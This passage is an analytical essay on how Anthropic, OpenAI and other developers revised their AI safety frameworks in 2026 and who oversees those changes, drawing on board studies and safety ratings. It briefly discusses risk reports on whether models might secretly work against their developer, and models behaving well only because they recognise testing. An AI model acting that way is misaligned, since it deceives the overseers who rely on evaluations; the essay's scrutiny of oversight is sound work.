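Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

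Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even stop. Anthropic was already close to this problem on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked.

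Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case showing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company voluntarily published a report on this risk for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and its binding requirement. A director reviewing the draft should have asked whether the rule being removed was a bad one, one that was about to apply, or both.

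#### The objections

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0. They argued that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have been an obvious breach that outsiders and regulators could have used against the company. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was real. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

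They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. Some people had already lost trust in Anthropic because the company had let them believe the commitment was firmer than it was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode later included version 3.0 in a list of criticisms of Anthropic because it abandoned the unilateral promise to slow down or stop.

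Williams and Freund became more positive on closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for competition meant it never strictly had to. They thought an honest account of its limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic had also left its existing safeguards in place, and the new Risk Reports covered models it used only internally, which no other leading developer reported on in the same structured way.

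One of their suggestions is that Anthropic could have required the directors to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. That would have added little work and wouldn't have put the company at a disadvantage unless the directors found a reason to refuse. Anthropic won't promise to stop alone because of the collective action argument, but that argument doesn't explain why two executives should make the decision without the board.

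#### The new approval rule

Version 3.0 requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report in one situation, when marginal risk analysis (the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the existing danger) "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The trust can refuse, although it had no power to reject the revision that introduced this requirement.

Anthropic must explain its reasoning about competitors if its decision rests even partly on marginal risk, but it needs the two approvals only if that reasoning is a major part of the case. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether it is a major part, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably make the initial judgement. By contrast, the trust can declare on its own judgement that a report is "significantly redacted", which can trigger an outside review.

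The approval also applies to Risk Reports, not to model releases. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and a new model may come out in between with only a separate analysis, for which the policy requires no approval from either body. The trustees could therefore vote on the risks of a model that customers have been using for weeks. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks two questions that the policy does not answer: who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and what happens if management, the board and the trust disagree.

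#### Who approved the rewrite?

The rules required the board to approve version 3.0, and nothing suggests that Anthropic bypassed them. The changelog doesn't record the vote or the trustees' advice. If six directors voted, three of them elected by the trust, the other three could have tied the vote, and Dario Amodei could have broken the tie. If the vote took place before Chris Liddell joined in mid-February, the trust hadn't elected three of the five directors, who were a majority. So the approval doesn't show that any trust-elected director supported the change.

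Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund. He is married to Daniela Amodei, so two directors, Daniela and Dario Amodei, had a family tie to the draft's main author. Neither is known to have recused themselves. The tie is weaker than a financial conflict, because Karnofsky had nothing obvious to gain personally and Dario Amodei had to propose the change in any case. But Anthropic does not allow anyone with close family at the company to be an outside reviewer of its Risk Reports. By that standard, the independent review of version 3.0 had to come from the other directors and the trustees.

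### Version 3.2 and the trust's new powers

Nine weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic gave the trust three new rights under the RSP. The trust can require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and it receives regular briefings on model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

| Matter | Trust's role in version 3.0 | Trust's role in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
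| Changing the RSP | Gives advice; the board approves | Same |
| Ordinary Risk Reports | Receives them after executives approve them | Same |
| Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Must approve, as must the board | Same |
| Starting an outside review | Can trigger one by judging a highly capable model's report significantly redacted | Can also require one for any report |
| Choosing the reviewers | Gives advice, as does the board | Must approve; the board gives advice |
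| Briefings | No provision | Regular |
| Changing the Frontier Safety Roadmap | Receives the roadmap | Same |

The right to an outside review helps the trust most, whose members at the time included no specialist in AI safety research. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or belong to an organisation whose survival depends on the company's goodwill. They see the report with almost nothing blacked out and can publish their criticisms, subject to confidentiality.

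Anthropic still picks the candidates for reviewer, but the trust can veto them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could have hired a reviewer friendly to the company even after the trustees raised doubts.

The main weakness is that outside review comes after the company's decision. The two executives approve a report and then send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. If the trustees ask for a review because a safeguard looks weak, they will probably get the answer more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

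The briefings could help with the delay, because they cover plans as well as finished reports. For example, a trustee who learns in May that Anthropic will train a much stronger model in July could ask about its safeguards while there's still time to change them. But "regularly" could mean every week or twice a year.

### The smaller revisions of 2026

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, while versions 3.3 and 3.4 revised thresholds and reporting rules. Several changes in these three versions affect who checks the company's work.

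In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report, but version 3.4 commits it only to seeking comprehensive internal feedback. The new wording allows an employee who worked on a model to give the feedback on its report, though Anthropic may still use people from other teams. The policy's changelog lists a change to the use of internal feedback under version 3.1, but Anthropic's web page on that update described two other changes and called the rest small edits for style and clarity.

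Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team of experts. Now the model must be able to replace, from design to release, one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. But the harm only has to be comparable to Covid-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

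The threshold for automated research changed twice. Version 3.4 clarifies that a model doesn't cross it if overall AI progress is steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that when progress is steady, AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and heavy redaction can make an outside review compulsory only for such models. The longer Anthropic takes to recognise that a model has crossed the threshold, the more the trust's right to request a review matters, because nothing else in the policy would force one.

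Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to share complete Risk Reports with only 200 people, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The others get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. This is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer employees able to raise concerns if the public version hides too much, which Anthropic had counted on them to do. Version 3.4 partly makes up for this by requiring the company to disclose every redaction to the public.

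### What the trustees and directors have said and done

No trustee is publicly known to have supported or criticised version 2.2 or version 3.0. Dario Amodei, a director, has defended version 3.0, though he spoke as the executive who had proposed it. Mowshowitz reported that Amodei, replying to Calvin in October 2026, argued that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed steps that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. The delay is evidence that Anthropic can still hold a model back without the old promise, but Amodei didn't attribute the delay to the board or the trust.

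It is unclear whether the trust has used its powers under version 3.2. By late October, the testing group METR had questioned the methods behind an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. If this was a formal review under the RSP, the trust must have approved the choice of METR. But Anthropic can also arrange reviews voluntarily, so METR's work doesn't show that the trustees asked for one. They may also have requested a review that was kept private.

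Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is an example of what the trustees have to judge. It spends more than 60 pages on whether models might secretly work against the company. One of its main claims is that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It gives four arguments for that claim, two of which support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent of one another, but not if they share a flaw, such as models recognising when they are being tested, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report. The company also asked Claude to review the assessment. The new right is most useful for questions like this, because an outside reviewer could tell the trustees how far the arguments overlap.

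The other power, to approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, is not known to have been used. Either Anthropic has not needed the two approvals or it has not announced them.

Anthropic's board has set up a safety and risk committee. According to Sharma, Anthropic's registration statement describes the committee as helping to oversee the safety and security of models. SaferAI had marked Anthropic down in 2025 for lacking such a committee. But the RSP doesn't mention the committee, so it has no stated role in revising the policy or approving a Risk Report.

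### Why the promises loosened while the trust's role grew

Anthropic's earlier commitment not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards needed little judgement to enforce, because even a journalist could point out a clear breach. Version 3.0 replaced much of that commitment with reasoning about risks, benefits and competitors, which someone has to check. The trust is an obvious choice because its members have no financial stake in the answer.

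A model might be able to help a well-funded group design a new pathogen before Anthropic can protect the model's weights from a hostile state. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or invoke its exception for competition, in which case it would have lobbied the US government for regulation. Under version 3.4, it can go ahead and explain why in a Risk Report. If the explanation depends mainly on competitors having similar models, the trust can refuse to approve the report. If it depends mainly on the model's benefits, the two executives decide, and the trust can ask for an outside review afterwards.

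The trust's role has therefore grown in applying the policy but not in changing it. Anthropic can revise any of the trust's powers under the RSP the same way it created them, with the board's approval and the trustees' advice. If the trustees refused to approve a Risk Report, the executives could propose removing the approval rule. The trustees would then have to rely on their directors to vote against the change.

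Anthropic has also moved part of its safety plan to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains its goals for security, alignment and safeguards. The company shares this document with the board and the trust but can change it without their consent. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to match all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic promises to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't meet it, but the directors and trustees would have no vote if it did.

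## Can a change in scrutiny be traced to the changes in membership?

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can trace a published revision of either company's framework to a change in the people overseeing it. Dates alone can't show a link, because both companies have changed members so often since 2023 that almost every revision came within a year after an appointment or resignation. Comparisons with periods when the policy changed but the members didn't, and with other developers that rewrote their frameworks under different bodies, are more useful. Both suggest that turnover was at most a minor cause.

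### The four conditions

A change of members altered a revision only if the change came before the decision, the body had a say in that decision, the new members disagreed with the old ones on the matter, and the company would have published something else without the new members.

| Condition | Evidence that would show it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The change came first | Dates of appointments, drafts and votes | Most appointment dates and the day each version took effect |
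| The body had a say | The framework, company charter and committee mandate | Most of the rules, but not the mandate of OpenAI's committee |
| New members differed from old | Earlier writing, speeches and votes | The views of a few members, chiefly Paul Christiano |
| The outcome would have been different | Vote counts, rejected drafts, or a similar company without turnover | No votes or drafts, and only rough comparisons |

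The date a policy version takes effect may not show who oversaw its drafting, because membership may have changed since then. A new member's vote also matters only if it can change the result. Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board shortly before version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Even with the support of the trust's other appointees, he could have blocked the rewrite only if another director also objected or Vas Narasimhan had already joined, because Dario Amodei could break a tie. Liddell could still have changed the draft by arguing against part of it before the vote, but such arguments seldom leave a public record.

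OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, appeared within weeks of the old directors' departure, so it meets the condition on timing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, also knew far more about AI policy than the new directors did. But the beta promised directors monthly reports, and OpenAI dropped that promise in version 2, when Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher, was on the board. If a weaker board led to weaker rights under the framework, we would expect the reverse.

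The periods without turnover are more informative. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the same four members when the company issued version 2 in April 2025 and when it announced another rewrite in August 2026. Anthropic's trust had the same three members from 21 January to 9 July 2026. During those months, Anthropic dropped the RSP's central promise in version 3.0 and gave the trust more power over Risk Reports in version 3.2. A change of trustees can't explain why these two versions went in such different directions, because the trustees were the same for both. Such a change could still help explain why the 2026 versions differ from those of 2024 and 2025, when Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson were still trustees. Changes on Anthropic's board are harder to rule out as a cause, since Narasimhan joined in spring 2026.

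Version 3.2 is nevertheless the most plausible case of a newcomer strengthening scrutiny. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the trust three months earlier, and his California working group had favoured outside assessment of AI developers' risks in its 2025 report. Version 3.2 let the trust require outside reviews. But the trust could only advise on that change, and Anthropic had another reason to make it, because critics had just faulted version 3.0 for loosening the policy. Cuéllar had also been a trustee when version 3.0 took effect.

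OpenAI's next version of the Preparedness Framework should provide a better test. Christiano joined the board three weeks after the company announced the rewrite, and he published his views on the risk of losing control of AI when he joined. If the new version lets the committee halt a training run, a power OpenAI did not mention in its August plans, his arrival would be a plausible cause. Outsiders would still need a draft from before September to rule out that managers had already decided to add this power.

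### Studies of boards in other industries

Nine published revisions, one at OpenAI and eight at Anthropic, are too few for a statistical test. If having a specialist on a body doubled the chance that it demanded an amendment, from 20 to 40 per cent, detecting that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 80 revisions with a specialist and 80 without. Researchers who study boards elsewhere can compare hundreds of companies.

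#### Independence

Independent directors have a mixed record. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) compared 934 large American companies and found that those with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but found no evidence that this improved their performance. Similarly, OpenAI reformed its board after a crisis, so any comparison of the company before and after the reform also includes the effects of the crisis.

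Fraud is more like a badly weakened safety framework than low profit is, because directors are supposed to catch it. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud*, Beasley (1996) matched 75 companies that had published fraudulent accounts with 75 similar companies that had not. Outsiders held about 50 per cent of board seats at the fraudulent companies and 65 per cent at the others. Honest managers may be more willing to appoint outsiders, which could explain this large gap.

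Sudden deaths avoid this problem, because a director who dies unexpectedly has not left over a dispute or to take another job. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, studied such deaths at American companies between 1994 and 2007. Share prices fell by 0.85 per cent on average when an independent director died, so investors evidently thought the individuals mattered. But share prices reflect value to shareholders, and a director who oversees safety well might lower them by delaying a profitable but dangerous model.

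The finding that carries over best is that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at companies that were hard to learn about. It comes from *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010), which covers 2000 to 2005 and uses the fact that American reforms in the early 2000s forced some companies to add outside directors while others already complied. The paper measures how easy a company was to learn about partly by how many financial analysts followed it and how accurate their forecasts were.

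AI developers are among the hardest companies for outsiders to learn about, because the most important facts about them are unpublished test results that few people can interpret. On this evidence, replacing informed employees with independent directors, as OpenAI did on its committee in September 2024, could have made scrutiny worse unless the directors were specialists or had good access to staff. Kolter and Christiano can learn about a developer more easily than most outsiders could. The study measured company performance, so its result is less directly relevant to a veto over safety, where a director who advises poorly on strategy can still be a useful check on risk.

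#### Expertise

Audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, provide the best evidence on specialists. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 similar companies that didn't. The independence of the board or audit committee made no detectable difference to the likelihood of a correction. Corrections were much less likely where an independent director had financial expertise, and more likely where the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

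Investors draw a similar distinction when a company appoints someone to its audit committee. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, examined share prices in the three days around 702 appointments. Prices rose when the new director had accounting experience, but not when the director had more general financial experience, such as running a company. The rise occurred mainly at companies whose governance was already fairly strong.

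Both results suggest that people like Kolter and Christiano are better appointments than bankers and retired officials, at least for judging safety tests. The second also suggests that an alignment researcher would achieve less on Anthropic's trust, which can only advise on revisions, than on a body that could reject them. But accountants work from detailed public rules, and a company that breaks them may have to correct its accounts. AI safety testing has no comparable rules, so two qualified specialists could read the same Risk Report and disagree about whether it is adequate.

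#### Risk committees at banks

Banks resemble AI developers in that much of the harm from a disaster falls on other people. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score covered the chief risk officer's rank and pay, how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its independent members had banking experience. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

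The study supports giving a committee access, experienced members and a powerful official to work with. It cannot isolate the effect of changing one member, because its score combines members' characteristics with formal arrangements. Banks may also have built stronger committees because they were already cautious.

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. The experts seem to have understood the risks and supported taking them, which was reasonable for shareholders at the time. An AI specialist might similarly be confident enough to approve a release that would frighten a layman. A specialist's goals therefore matter as well as their knowledge. OpenAI's directors have a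 duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, which addresses this problem.

Even if researchers could find enough AI developers to compare, they would have no good measure of whether a developer's board made the right decision. A weak AI safety framework may do no visible harm for years, or may fail only once. Bank boards are easier to judge because a bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, and regulators inspect it in the meantime.

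### Who reviews changes at other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI provide a rough comparison, but outsiders can seldom tell who their reviewers are.

| Developer | Who reviews or handles changes | Are the people named? | Could outsiders trace turnover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | No | No |
| Meta | The Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | Meta names its Chief AI Officer | For one post |
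| xAI | Internal governance structures, with "risk owners" for particular risks | The risk owners are anonymous | No |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The company reassesses the framework at least once a year, and unspecified bodies review the result. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the oversight of other decisions in slightly more detail. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a council on artificial general intelligence includes senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. An outsider could learn that an Alphabet director had resigned without knowing whether that director had ever seen the framework.

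At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves models for deployment and oversees the process set out in the company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating the framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over the development or release of a model.

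Meta is the only one of the three where outsiders can compare a framework revision with a change in personnel. According to *Alexandr Wang*, a profile on Meta's website, Wang became the company's first Chief AI Officer in June 2025. Ten months later, Meta replaced its framework. In the earlier version, Meta had promised to "stop development" of a model with a critical risk that it could not reduce. Meta calls the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), but the Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that have retreated from promises to pause.

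Wang arrived before the revision and had authority over the process. But Meta had put him in charge of a new AI division, and the effect of his appointment can't be separated from that of the company's other changes. He is also an executive rather than an independent reviewer, so if he did cause the change, it would be evidence about the effect of new management.

xAI has issued at least three frameworks in under a year. The Future of Life Institute found no defined decision-maker or oversight body in the one from August 2025. In its latest, from June 2026, xAI (2026) describes internal governance meant to satisfy the law and assigns responsibility for reducing risks to "risk owners". SpaceX had bought the company in February, so its ultimate owners and directors changed between the two, but that doesn't establish who wrote or approved the new text.

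### Competition, new laws and stronger models

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Their reviewing bodies have little in common: Anthropic consults a trust, OpenAI has a committee of its nonprofit's board, and the other two rely mainly on management. A shared pressure is a simpler explanation than four unrelated changes of personnel.

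Competition is the most obvious possible cause. Anthropic gave it as the reason for version 3.0 of its policy, and OpenAI added its clause on rivals in 2025. Google DeepMind now also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable, because a release adds little risk if similar public models already have few safeguards. It may also accept security that only matches what other developers apply to comparable models.

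The four companies aren't fully independent cases, because they read and copy one another's policies. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, anything that weakened scrutiny at Anthropic could have affected the whole industry. Competition also explains only why managers wanted looser promises, not why the people above them agreed. A different board might have refused, but none of these companies' reviewing bodies is known to have refused such a change, so there is no refusal to compare the other cases with.

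New laws explain the form of the frameworks better than they explain the loosening. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance that puts their framework into practice. The European Union's code of practice goes further by calling for a board committee or other independent body to oversee how companies manage the most serious risks. In the provisions the Future of Life Institute cites, neither requires such a body to approve a revision.

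The influence of these laws is easiest to see at xAI. In August 2025 the company wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk that its tests identified. On 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) published a framework that it said complied with the act. Six months later it adopted the European code's terms and promised to go ahead with a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. The laws therefore seem to have made xAI's wording stricter, and there is no sign that a new reviewer demanded the change. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same two sets of rules.

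Law could also have encouraged some loosening, since a company has a reason to promise less once California can fine it for breaking its own framework. This is a weaker explanation for the Preparedness Framework and the RSP, because OpenAI and Anthropic use separate documents for their legal duties. Law may also explain some of the new oversight. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which fits the European code's request, so the directors who joined in 2026 need not be the reason for it.

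Advances in the models best explain when the companies rewrote their policies. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before first applying it, and published version 3.0 of its policy as its models neared a threshold. OpenAI announced its latest rewrite 11 days after disclosing that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Such capabilities arrived quickly, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

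When a model approaches a threshold, the company must build the safeguards it promised, hold the model back or change the promise. It has to decide at that point whoever is on its board, but membership could still influence which option it chooses. That influence would be easiest to detect where a new rule differs from what one would expect given competition and the law. Anthropic's decision to give its trust a right to outside review is one such case, since no competitor had done the same. The evidence from the other revisions gives little reason to look for causes beyond the pressures that every developer faced.

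### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute grades developers about twice a year, so it has scores from before and after several changes in membership. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the next edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Both have a category for governance and accountability.

| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Known changes between the two cut-off dates |
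|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | Two trustees and a director left; one trustee and two directors joined |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Larry Summers left |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C− | Members of its reviewing bodies are not public |
| Meta | D | D+ | None known |
| xAI | D | F | SpaceX bought the company |

Anthropic had the most turnover and a better grade, but the two are probably unrelated. Three of the category's four indicators concern whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute's earlier edition noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic had done so by the later edition. OpenAI already had a public policy, but reviewers thought its treatment of employees didn't always match it.

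The remaining indicator covers a company's structure and mandate, and its evidence was too old to reflect the turnover. For Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute reused its entry from the summer of 2025, which describes the trust's power to choose most of the board as still being phased in. By June 2026, the trust's appointees had gained a majority and lost it. The entry for OpenAI dated from the previous edition.

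Small movements in the grades may also reflect changes in the panel's membership. The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, as two people left and one joined. Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them grade every category. If four reviewers graded governance, one of them could move Anthropic's average from B− to B by raising its grade slightly more than a full letter.

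A separate category grades the companies' safety frameworks, including how each company oversees its risks. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B− after version 3.0, although the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse its retreat on pausing. Reviewers gave Anthropic credit for detailed thresholds, a named official in charge and outside reviews. OpenAI stayed at C+. The institute recommended removing the OpenAI leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, a rule change that new directors wouldn't bring about just by joining the board.

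These ratings are useful for comparing written commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news coverage and what companies disclose. Hard questions that a director asks in private would therefore not change the score. Christiano, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs and the two bankers on OpenAI's board all joined after the June cut-off, so neither edition of the index could take them into account.
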